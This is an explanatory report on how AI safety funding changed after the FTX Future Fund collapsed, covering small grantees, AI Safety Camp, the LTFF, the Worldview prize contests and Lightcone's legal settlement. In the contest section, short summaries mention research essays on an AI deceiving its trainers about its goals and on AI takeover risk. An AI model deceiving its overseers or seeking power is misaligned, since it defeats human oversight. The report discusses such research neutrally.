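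## Newcomers, independent researchers and training programmes

Some of the AI grants missing from the July lists were probably small payments to people just entering the field. By June 2022 the Future Fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000 across all its causes. These made up 45% of its grants but less than 2% of its money, and regrantors had chosen nearly all of them.

Many of these grants paid for somebody's time. The FTX Future Fund reported more than 30 grants to develop talent and help people change careers, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000 depending on the length of the grant and the person's seniority. It promised Thomas Kwa $37,500 and Evan Murphy $30,000 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng $42,600 for a salary and computing. The grants for students' summer research were smaller, with a maximum of $20,000. Twenty at that maximum would have cost $400,000, about a quarter of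 what the fund promised Lionel Levine's group at Cornell.

Kwa later joined METR, the evaluation group that grew out of ARC, and was the first author of its 2025 paper on how long a task AI agents can complete. The fund hoped to start careers like this, but this one is weak evidence that Kwa needed the grant, because someone able to do that work might also have entered the field through a job or another funder.

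### Why small recipients were more exposed

Suppose a researcher leaves a job for an eight-month grant of $40,000, paid in two halves, and the donor goes bankrupt after four months. The researcher has spent the first $20,000 on rent and food. The second $20,000 will not arrive, and the bankruptcy estate may try to recover the first. The researcher would need $40,000 in savings to finish the work and cover a possible claim. The Center for AI Safety faced the same kind of claim, but it had $5.9 million in the bank.

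It is also hard to find another funder for a small project. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, pointed out in 2026 that checking a $25,000 grant can take nearly as much work as checking a $250,000 one, and that many institutions don't make grants that small. Small recipients also had little to negotiate with. The estate reached a settlement with Effective Ventures, but the blogger Elizabeth, whose emails went unanswered, could not get a written assurance that the estate would not sue her.

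Individuals do have some advantages. They have no staff to lay off, and many people with machine learning skills can quickly find a well-paid job, so a person may recover much faster than their research does.

Some individuals also had a second funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $25,000 for Elizabeth Van Nostrand in the second half of 2022. The LTFF gave the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her pay for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety nonprofit, paid the other half. Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge doctoral student, found no other funder in the weeks he had.

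Three people are too few to prove much, but the LTFF's grant to Kosoy suggests that newcomers lack the evidence funders rely on. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who assessed it, wrote that he had engaged relatively little with her main research agenda. He relied on positive references and her contributions to online discussions. A newcomer has few of either, so losing a first grant is probably worse than losing a later one. Open Philanthropy's career-transition grants helped some newcomers.

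### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and gives people a first try at AI safety research. Participants work online in small teams for about three months, alongside a job or degree. In recent editions, each project has had a research lead, who writes a plan and interviews potential teammates. Most leads are not established researchers, so the camp can take many more people than MATS, a selective full-time programme that pairs newcomers with well-known mentors. The camp's first eight editions had 251 participants in 74 teams.

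The Future Fund promised AI Safety Camp $290,000. According to the camp's appeal for its tenth edition, the organisers froze $255,000 of FTX money after FTX failed, in case the estate claimed it. The camp had therefore probably received most of the promised money, although the $255,000 may include other FTX grants.

In June 2023 the camp's organisers had to freeze a year's salary for three people. At the usual rate of $7,000 a month each, that comes to $252,000, so the frozen FTX money was almost certainly meant for these salaries. The operations coordinator had to leave. The other two organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition in early 2024 as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends.

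Ellen and Linsefors had asked Open Philanthropy in early 2023 to replace the FTX money, but it had declined. Ellen wrote that the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's programmes, which mostly supported university courses, people making early career decisions and schemes that selected "highly talented" young people. He also suspected that his sharp online criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped. This is only the applicant's account. Ellen knew of at least one other training organisation whose request to replace FTX money had failed.

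SFF and the LTFF were the obvious alternatives, but the same person had evaluated the camp for both in the previous round, so applying to two funders had given it only one opinion. This time he was too busy to evaluate the camp again, and he told the organisers he guessed that he was not very interested in most of their projects.

In early 2024 Ellen and Linsefors announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they would not run a tenth edition of the camp without funding. By then one private donor had given €5,000. Five more had offered $7,000 through Manifund, but these five would get their money back unless others added $21,000.

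### Were the funders right to refuse?

Commenters on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* disagreed. One thought there was a better than 30% chance that funders had a good reason, and questioned Ellen's ability to tell good research from bad. Ellen believes nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and accepts only projects that aim to stop or restrict its development. Linsefors replied that she chose most of the camp's projects herself, and took almost anything with a reasonable plan and an explanation of how it could reduce the risk. She thought it was better to let people follow their own ideas, because the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet.

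A former participant thought the camp had less impact than MATS but cost about a fiftieth as much. The donor who gave the €5,000 worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and thought he might never have entered the field without the camp. Ellen later counted six alumni at Apollo, including its two co-founders.

These alumni are impressive, but people who enjoyed the camp and stayed in the field are the most likely to speak up for it. The organisers cited an estimated cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Even the upper figure is less than the Future Fund promised Kwa for one person's research. But some alumni would have become researchers without the camp, and the estimate depends on how many, which is hard to know.

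Other funders did support work that started at the camp. AI Safety Camp listed $1.4 million in later grants to its projects. One project, on policy for high-risk AI, received $184,000 from SFF and $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. It makes sense for one funder to wait until the camp has produced a promising team and then fund only that team, but if every funder does this, nobody funds the camp.

The camp lost its funding for salaries when FTX collapsed, and it stayed short of money because other funders doubted it or did not fund programmes of its kind. A programme they liked better would probably have been short of money for less time.

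### How the camp recovered

The appeal eventually worked. Around the middle of 2024, Ellen announced that donors had covered the organisers' back pay and their salaries for the tenth edition, and thanked the donors for getting the camp "out of a pickle".

The next appeal, around the turn of 2025, shows how little the organisers were prepared to live on. With $15,000 in donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, the two organisers, by then Ellen and Robert Kralisch, would each have received $18,000 and supported ten projects without running a full edition. With $40,000 in donations, they would each have received $30,500 and run 25 projects. They would have needed $300,000 to pay stipends to participants in 40 projects.

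The estate's deadline for lawsuits had passed by then, but the camp counted only the $21,000 as surplus. It is not clear whether the organisers had given up the frozen $255,000 or were still holding it aside.

| Year | Main funding events | What happened at the camp |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $130,000 from SFF | Continued |
| 2022 | $290,000 promised by the Future Fund | Continued |
| 2023 | FTX money frozen; Open Philanthropy declined to replace it | Coordinator left |
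| 2024 | Private donations | Volunteers ran the ninth edition; donors later covered back pay |
| 2025 | $90,000 from SFF, plus up to $110,000 to match other donations | Tenth edition ran |
| 2026 | $227,000 through SFF, plus a further $28,000 | Eleventh edition ran |

SFF's published rounds list no grants to the camp from 2022 to 2024. Of the $227,000 the camp received through SFF in 2026, $90,000 came from Jaan Tallinn and $137,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was therefore funding the camp three years after Open Philanthropy's staff had turned the camp down. The camp may have improved in the meantime, but different people also made the decision.

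The matching offer made ordinary donors more important. In its appeal for a twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp said SFF would match each dollar that donors gave by the end of March 2026, and asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs. The match brings in new donors, but the camp has to find them to collect the full amount, which takes time from the two people who also run the programme.

### Two other training programmes

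AI Safety Support helps people enter the field. Linsefors also helped start it. The Future Fund promised it $200,000, the same amount that SFF had given it in the first half of 2021. That earlier grant put it in a better position than someone whose first grant came from FTX. In 2023 SFF gave $269,000 to another group, Holtman Systems Research, through AI Safety Support's legal entity. The entity had therefore survived, but the money was not for AI Safety Support's own work, so it did not replace the FTX grant.

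The ML Safety Scholars Program was to receive up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students for nine weeks, or $4,900 per student at full size. AI Safety Camp's normal budget for its tenth edition was $313,000 for about 160 people, or roughly $2,000 each. These costs are hard to compare directly because the Scholars Program taught a full course, while AI Safety Camp organised part-time projects.

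Timing probably mattered more than cost. The course was for the summer of 2022, so the teaching was due to finish before FTX failed, whereas AI Safety Camp had to pay its organisers every year. Losing a grant of the same size does much less damage once the work is over, though the people who ran it may still face a claim for the money.

### The LTFF in 2023

Someone who had lost a small grant would naturally turn to the LTFF. The fund made 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023, an average of about $37,000, according to its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It approved 37% of applications, and its median response time was 29 days.

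The fund was already under pressure. Applications averaged 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. FTX's collapse explains only part of this growth, much of which came earlier, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 must have attracted people too. At its earlier approval rate and average grant, the fund would have spent about $1.25 million a month on 90 monthly applications. On 3 July 2023 it had $993,000 in reserve.

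The fund's managers had raised the funding bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for work on the long-term future. By their ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have failed the new bar. In 2023 they also temporarily put on hold the lowest-rated 40% or so of the applications that passed it. If the applications in mid-2023 were similar to those that won grants in early 2022, only about 43% would have received money without a delay, so newcomers who had lost FTX grants had a harder time replacing them there.

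The LTFF had also relied on the same few donors as the rest of the field. It reported that about 45% of its 2022 funding came from Open Philanthropy. SFF gave it about $2.1 million in 2021 but nothing in its 2022 rounds.

Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while also working at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the two organisations decided to separate, and EA Funds announced that she would step down as chair. Open Philanthropy replaced its direct support with an offer of $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. This gave the LTFF more independence when it badly needed money. The match was a sensible compromise because it rewarded the fund for finding other donors, but applicants had to wait to see how much those donors would give. EA Funds said the match was used up by 21 December.

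The LTFF could have helped more people by paying each of them less. Habryka usually set stipends about 30% below industry pay, which he thought was enough to keep good researchers without attracting people who only wanted easy money. One grant that the LTFF had approved but not yet paid, $220,000 for a year's work by the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, equalled more than a fifth of the July reserve. Habryka wondered whether the field should cut stipends and accept losing some talent so that it could better withstand funding shocks, but he was very unsure. Lower stipends would have favoured people with savings, who were already the best able to cope with losing a grant.

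### The LTFF closes

The LTFF survived the shortage but closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in nine years. It had about $3.7 million left, much more than in July 2023. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers wanted to spend their time on other things. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, also wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, were legally awkward for its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

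The old managers were still to decide how about three quarters of the remaining money would be divided among existing applicants and other longtermist projects. The rest was seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has new staff. Like the LTFF, it accepts applications at any time, including from people with no connections. Parikh thought newcomers had more places to apply than when the LTFF began, because other funders now ran large programmes for technical research and career changes. But Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, another fund open to ordinary donors, is also closing.

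The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million and usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Until it raises more, it can pay for roughly 7 to 100 grants of that size.

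## The AI Worldview Prize: paying for disagreement

Remmelt Ellen suspected that criticising Open Philanthropy had hurt AI Safety Camp's chances of a grant. Whether or not he was right, researchers who depend on a few donors have a reason to agree with them, so the donors may not find out when they are mistaken. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered money to anyone who could change its mind about AI.

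The FTX Future Fund announced the contest on 23 September, with prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work published by 23 December. The staff thought they might be giving AI too much or too little attention, or focusing on the wrong parts of the problem, and they wanted to find out before allocating hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to test prizes as a way to give money away at scale.

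### The probabilities and the prizes

The contest had three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the staff defined as AI that changes the world about as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less would. A catastrophe meant that people lose control of AGI and humanity goes extinct or loses much of its potential. The starting probabilities were Nick Beckstead's personal estimates.

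| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

An essay could also win $200,000 by becoming the standard reference on one of the questions, or the standard critique of Beckstead's position, even if it didn't change his numbers. If nobody won any of these prizes, the fund planned to give $50,000 to each of the three most useful entries and $15,000 to each of at least three more, for a total of at least $195,000.

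The fund's decision was final, and its staff did not promise to read every entry. They expected to rely partly on people they trusted to point out good ones. As a check on the staff's fairness, the company Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events in the near future. The panel would review some of the popular or nominated entries and could recommend prizes for ones the staff had passed over. But if the panel thought an essay deserved $1.5 million and the staff disagreed, the essay's author was guaranteed only $200,000.

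### How an entry could have won

Beckstead wrote that he broadly agreed with Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, who had estimated the risk by giving a probability to each premise of an argument. Beckstead would probably change his mind if someone showed that those probabilities should be much higher or lower.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose a catastrophe requires that developers build AI systems with goals of their own (60%), that some of these systems seek power nobody meant them to have (50%), and that people fail to stop them (50%). Multiplying the three gives 15%. An essayist studies how engineers have caught dangerous faults in other technologies and convinces Beckstead that the last figure should be 20%. The total falls to 6%, below the 7% threshold, and the essayist wins $500,000. To win $1.5 million, they would have to convince him that the last figure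 should be below 10%.

A pessimist would have had a harder time. Convincing Beckstead that people would certainly fail to stop the systems would have raised the total only to 30%, short of the 35% threshold. The top prize also required stronger evidence from pessimists. Moving someone from 15% to 3% takes evidence about six times as likely if the catastrophe isn't coming as if it is, while moving them to 75% takes a ratio of 17 in the other direction.

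In the comments on the Future Fund announcement, Nuño Sempere objected to thresholds altogether. Two essays might together move Beckstead past a line that neither could reach alone, and an author with evidence on both sides would do better to leave half of it out. He suggested paying in proportion to how far each essay moved the probabilities. (The rules did allow partial credit when several entries crossed a threshold together.)

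Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small changes of mind are worth disproportionately little. Suppose a funder divides $100 million equally between projects that help if AGI comes early and projects that help if it comes late. If the funder becomes one percentage point more confident that AGI will come early, it moves $1 million to the early projects, and each dollar moved does about 1% more good, a gain of $10,000. A ten-point change moves $10 million, and each dollar moved does about 10% more good, a gain of $1 million. Sempere accepted that large changes might be much more valuable, but still thought a funder should reward information instead of changed minds. His point about one-sided evidence is serious, because a funder that wants candour should not pay people to hide what they know.

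### The contest after FTX failed

The fund's team resigned about six weeks before the deadline. In a personal note added to the announcement, Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably not be paid, and there is no sign that anyone received one.

The Effective Altruism Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), a list of posts with the contest's tag, includes 16 apparent entries posted up to the day after the resignation, five of them by one person. David Johnston posted the last of these, an unfinished draft he had labelled "aborted", on 11 November. Some of the most popular entries were on LessWrong, whose own *Future Fund Worldview Prize* list includes Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk and a long post by a user called porby arguing that strong general AI is coming soon.

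Entrants had less to lose than grantees, since the fund had promised only to judge their work. But some had already put in a lot of time. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) described spending a couple of weeks on research and planning five more, and asked whether another funder would replace the money. Geoffrey Miller, who was also drafting an essay, answered that the $1.5 million prize had always seemed unlikely to be won. He suggested spending about $1 million on a larger number of smaller prizes.

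Eleven days after the resignation, Open Philanthropy stepped in with much less money. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a new contest with similar aims so that people's work would not be wasted. He later confirmed that anything published since 23 September would be eligible. In the comments, porby wrote that the entry would almost certainly not have existed without the Future Fund's prize or some other payment, so the Future Fund's contest produced at least one piece of research without paying for it. A more recent prize had also given porby a reason to withhold information to make an entry look more original, though porby published it anyway.

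### Open Philanthropy's version

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000. That total was 15% of the Future Fund's largest single prize. The contest kept the Future Fund's questions about catastrophe and about AGI by 2043, but dropped the one about AGI by 2100.

The new rules fixed several problems people had complained about. They set no thresholds, and the judges gave two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and one third to whether it clarified the relevant concepts. The judges also considered every good-faith entry. One commenter had wanted the Future Fund to do this, because half the winners of an earlier Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no attention on the forum. Linchuan Zhang had argued that three months was too short for anyone who didn't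 already have a counterargument in mind. The deadline was now the end of May 2023, which gave anyone who had started when the Future Fund announced its prize eight months.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, who stayed anonymous so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to one person's beliefs. Their probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and Beckstead would have paid $500,000 for an essay that moved his own estimate to either figure. Their probabilities of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which is wider than the range between Beckstead's thresholds. People at one organisation, with access to much the same arguments, already disagreed by as much as the changes of view the Future Fund had hoped to pay for, which makes it less likely that any single essay would have settled the matter.

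Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and gave the two first prizes to Quintin Pope and to a team of three, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable. Halperin's team argued that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. If investors expected it, they would have less reason to save, because they would expect to be much richer soon, or dead, and real interest rates would be higher than they are. Matthew Barnett was not sure the reasoning worked, because the prospect of longer lives or huge returns might make people save more, which would push rates down.

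The other winners were David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates. Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that a model would, by default, deceive its trainers about its goals. Freitas-Groff used comparable past events to estimate the risk of an AI takeover, and Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

Bates published his essay in October 2022 for the Future Fund's prize. He combined forecasters' estimates for each step towards a catastrophe using the geometric mean of their odds, which gives less influence to very high estimates. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, this method gives about 9%, while the ordinary average is 25.5%. One commenter thought Bates should have used the ordinary average, which would put his headline risk at 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, which has a better record on complex events, but objected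 that Bates had treated the steps as independent. This is a more serious problem, because a forecaster who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next.

Open Philanthropy paid the prizes in August 2023, according to Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). It also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had not entered the contest. The institute had run a tournament in which participants forecast threats to humanity's survival and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

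### Did anyone change their mind?

When a commenter asked how Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft wrote that he would not interpret the winning entries as having moved the judges "a ton". He was also not surprised that the winners were less worried about AI than the judges were, because the contest was meant to attract challenges. Another commenter asked whether any entry had changed any judge's estimate, or whether the contest had been less useful than hoped, but the thread contains no reply.

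The judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers therefore couldn't tell which points had persuaded anyone, and expected most of the work to be wasted. He had a good case, because after reading 135 essays the judges could have written a page on what they had learned with little extra effort.

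### Who should judge?

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the choice of judges in both contests. In 2022 he asked the Future Fund to add judges less worried about AI than a typical effective altruist. In 2023 he argued that groups of like-minded people tend to reinforce their views, and that a foundation would normally fill most of a prize panel with outside experts.

A commenter called Larks answered that Open Philanthropy was trying to inform its own decisions. If it put a social conservative on the panel and an essay won her over with arguments that Open Philanthropy found unconvincing, it would have gained nothing. Schukraft had considered outside judges but decided that they would find it harder to represent Open Philanthropy's point of view. He also admitted that his colleagues might miss an excellent argument if it came in an unfamiliar style. Thorstad replied that the arguments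 Open Philanthropy finds compelling are not necessarily the ones that are compelling.

Larks was right about what the prizes were for, but a funder can still learn something when informed outsiders admire an argument that did not persuade it. The Future Fund's design allowed for this, since its staff would reward what convinced them and the superforecasters could point out what the staff had missed. Open Philanthropy could have kept a small version of the superforecaster panel.

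Others objected that the Future Fund was paying people to change Beckstead's mind rather than to be right. Jay Bailey warned that so much money could bias entrants' beliefs, and planned to work out his probabilities before looking at the fund's. A commenter, Pablo, pointed out that an essay confirming the fund's estimates could also be useful, since a funder that is surer of its views might sensibly spend more now. Beckstead thought that a prize for this would complicate the contest, and that the best test of his views was the strongest arguments against them. His answer is reasonable, because nobody can check a forecast about 2043 in time to award a prize, and whether an essay changes a judge's mind is one of the few other measures available.

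A prize for disagreement works poorly if entrants can't see why the judge is hard to persuade. The commenter nostalgebraist noted that Open Philanthropy had already paid experts to review reports that Beckstead relied on. One economist had put the chance of explosive economic growth at around zero, yet Beckstead's announcement did not explain why such criticism had failed to persuade him. Tom Davidson, who wrote the reports, replied that the reviews were more favourable than nostalgebraist suggested and that he had published a response to each. Oliver Habryka, who thought the risk was high, had started an entry but didn't know which of Beckstead's beliefs he needed to change. The announcement probably included too little about Beckstead's reasoning, since both a sceptic and someone worried about the risk found it unclear what would persuade him. Yonatan Cale worried that entrants would attack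 arguments the fund didn't hold, and that the fund would take the unclaimed $1.5 million as evidence that it was right.

### Would grantees speak more freely?

The prize money alone gives a grantee little reason to criticize its funder. Open Philanthropy's $225,000 divided among 135 entries comes to about $1,700 each. For a researcher with a $200,000 grant, criticism that lowers the chance of renewal by even one percentage point costs $2,000 on average. A strong writer with a one-in-five chance of a $37,500 prize can expect $7,500, but a four-point drop in the chance of renewal would cancel that out. The prizes made most sense for people who already disagreed and had no grant to lose.

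A contest could still help by making criticism seem less dangerous. Grantees who see Open Philanthropy reward essays that call its fears exaggerated may conclude that they can safely say the same. Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million in grants to the Forecasting Research Institute in December 2022 and later gave it a prize for challenging Open Philanthropy's views, which is encouraging. But the tournament ended before those grants, and Open Philanthropy did not fund it, so it does not show that an existing grantee would have felt free to run one.

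The questions also covered much less than a grantee might want to criticise. Michael Dickens pointed out that nobody could win the Future Fund's main prizes by arguing that it should work on a different part of AI safety, although the staff had named this as one of the ways they might be wrong. Beckstead replied that they had wanted to start with something they could judge cleanly. Ellen's complaint that Open Philanthropy should not support AI companies did not fit either contest. Grantees often know which projects are going badly and which grants were a mistake, but neither funder offered a prize for telling them. Having another funder to turn to protects a researcher who makes such criticisms better than a prize does, and the Future Fund's collapse in November 2022 left the field with one fewer funder.

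## Lightcone Infrastructure

In 2022 Lightcone Infrastructure had three main funders, the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF, but two years later only SFF was left. Lightcone is a nonprofit in Berkeley with about seven core staff. It runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers publish work that never appears in a journal. Its head, Oliver Habryka, was also a manager of the LTFF, and he often criticises the organisations that fund the field, including his own funders.

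The two funders left for different reasons. FTX ran out of money, while Open Philanthropy's main backer, Good Ventures, still had plenty but no longer wanted to fund Lightcone's kind of work.

### What FTX paid

Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports that the bankruptcy estate wanted $4.9 million back. FTX had paid a $2 million grant in March 2022 and made 14 more transfers, worth $2.9 million, by October. The estate's court filings show what most of the money was for:

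| Date in 2022 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $2M | Grant |
| 8 July and 20 September | about $400,000 | Probably grants |
| 13 July and 18 August | $1M | Deposit on a hotel |
| 3 October | $1.5M | General support |

The $400,000 is the total minus the other payments. Protos describes the deposit as an additional $1 million, but the 14 transfers seem to include it. Without the deposit, the total is $3.9 million, which fits Habryka's figure of around $4 million in grants. Lightcone has no known unpaid FTX grants, so unlike many grantees it had probably received everything FTX had promised.

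Habryka wrote that Lightcone had spent almost all of the grant money by the time FTX failed, mainly on its shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The last $1.5 million had arrived only five weeks earlier, so much of it had probably gone to contracts Lightcone had already signed.

Lightcone's biggest commitment was the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it bought for $16.5 million on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, lent Lightcone about $20 million for the purchase and part of the repairs, at about $1 million a year in interest. The renovation cost at least $6 million in total.

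Habryka says that FTX never gave Lightcone money for the hotel but encouraged it to expand aggressively. He later guessed that without FTX nobody would have been willing to fund such a risky project. The Future Fund therefore influenced Lightcone's largest commitment, even if it didn't pay for it. After the Future Fund collapsed, Lightcone still had to pay the builders and the interest. By early 2023 it had paid its renovation bills and run out of money, and it stayed in the red until around the third quarter.

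### Why the shared offices closed

Lightcone opened its Berkeley offices in August 2021, and 500 to 600 people used or visited them. Three organisations were based there, including FAR, now FAR.AI. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, or $1.3 million a year. In late January 2023, Lightcone told members that the offices would close on 24 March.

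Habryka's stated reason for closing the offices was that he had lost trust in the assumption behind them, although the timing suggests a shortage of money. He had thought the offices were valuable because the AI safety and effective altruism communities were roughly on track to solve important problems, so helping them grow was good. FTX's collapse greatly strengthened his doubts about this, but he had written many of them down in October 2022, before the collapse.

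In those notes he worried that people concerned about AI risk had sped up the development of dangerous AI, and that much alignment research was really meant to make the field look respectable. He also thought the offices had made social hierarchies worse. He had given in to pressure to exclude interesting but socially awkward people, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. After the collapse he wrote that FTX was not a huge outlier in the community, where he saw a similar readiness to mislead people for a good cause.

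His colleague Ben had more practical reasons. Running two sites took too much of the team's attention, and the people in the offices had helped one another less than he had hoped.

The October notes are good evidence that Habryka's loss of trust was real, since he wrote them in the same month that FTX paid Lightcone $1.5 million. But the rented offices would probably have closed anyway, because Lightcone could not easily have found $110,000 a month in early 2023 and had originally planned to move the office to the hotel. The loss of trust led Habryka to make a clean break instead of reopening the office at the hotel.

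Ben interviewed the heads of the three organisations and 13 other members and judged that two months' notice gave them enough time to make new plans. FAR.AI, at least, kept growing. Lightcone turned the hotel into Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and research programmes.

### The estate's lawsuit

The FTX estate wrote to Lightcone in 2023, and Lightcone did not answer some of the letters. Habryka said he had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and that every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait before replying. He later thought this advice was a mistake.

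That year he saw good arguments that Lightcone owed FTX's creditors about $1.5 million, but he thought the estate might ask for as much as $4 million. This was the main reason Lightcone could not say whether it needed $3 million or $6 million. He asked his two remaining funders for money to repay the creditors. Open Philanthropy declined. SFF gave Lightcone a grant without saying whether it was for repayment, but the money barely covered Lightcone's existing bills.

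Lightcone offered the estate a large share of what it had, apparently about $700,000 out of $900,000. The estate refused without a counteroffer and sued in May 2024.

A commenter calculated that the offer was about 17.5% of the grants, and doubted that Lightcone's own lack of money justified such a low offer if the settlement would also have released other defendants. Lightcone was legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches reasoning skills. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR as a defendant, along with the company that owned the hotel and a new corporation called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. According to Habryka, the new corporation had done nothing except receive $50 in its bank account.

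The estate also alleged that Lightcone had used a material part of the grants for the hotel. If it could prove this, it might have a claim on a valuable building instead of a nearly empty bank account, though Tallinn had already lent more than the purchase price against the property. That possibility would have given the estate a reason to hold out for more than $700,000.

The two sides also disagreed about the $1 million deposit. FTX had sent it to a title company, which holds a buyer's money until a sale is complete. The estate called it a loan to Lightcone and found no record of repayment. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned the money and the title company still had it. The title company was due to return it just as FTX collapsed, when his contacts at FTX had gone and nobody answered at the sender's usual address. If he was right, the estate was suing Lightcone for $1 million that it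 could have collected from the title company. No public account explains what happened to the deposit.

By late 2024 the two sides had settled for $1.7 million, about 44% of the grants and more than twice what Lightcone had first offered. Lightcone spent about $600,000 more on lawyers, roughly 15% of the grants. Habryka said the case had taken most of his energy that year.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million, but part of it was an advance on future donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF's advisers recommend for Lightcone until the amounts withheld total $1.29 million. If they recommend $1 million, for example, Lightcone receives $500,000 and the other $500,000 counts towards that total. Some of SFF's future support for Lightcone therefore went to FTX's creditors.

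### Good Ventures withdraws

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It had expanded quickly and felt it had spread itself too thin, because each new area took up its leaders' time and they wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It apologised to the grantees and hoped that other donors would fund some of the work and make these fields less dependent on one funder.

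The announcement didn't name the areas. According to Habryka, one was building the rationality community, the people around LessWrong who try to improve how they reason. Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend that Good Ventures fund projects that did more than a trivial amount of this work, even if there were other reasons to fund them. This excluded Lightcone because it runs LessWrong, the community's main website.

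Habryka wrote that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was very much worth funding and Lightcone's other projects at least promising. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly confirmed this. He thought the two forums had been strongly positive for AI safety. In a 2020 survey of about 200 people doing promising work in its priority areas, Open Philanthropy had estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. (Rose warned that the survey would miss much of the harm a project did, because people it had helped were more likely to be in the sample.)

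But Rose also wrote that when Good Ventures withdrew, Open Philanthropy had not yet decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give. Because users write most of what appears on LessWrong, he expected the benefit of extra money to fall off faster there than at many other grantees. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. By Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding those, so Good Ventures' withdrawal ended what remained of the support.

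### The funder's side

Dustin Moskovitz answered critics for hours in an online discussion of the decision. He objected when they reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity. He wrote that grants also caused him stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer for him than money. He did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to "somebody I personally loathe". He also thought that rationalists' habit of judging ideas apart from their associations made room for fringe opinions, and he did not want to fund that.

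Habryka asked why Open Philanthropy couldn't judge Lightcone on how much it reduced the risk from AI. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to address the problem more selectively, but his impressions at the time of a grant had not predicted the results well enough. He didn't fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgement on this either, so he had set broader restrictions.

Another commenter suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent grantmaker and disclaim responsibility for the grantmaker's choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team convinced him that people would still blame him. As an example, he said that many people in San Francisco associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Boudin. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin.

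This makes it hard to get independent decisions from a single donor's money. Giving a hundred people budgets adds little independence if the donor feels responsible for every choice they make and will eventually stop funding the ones he dislikes.

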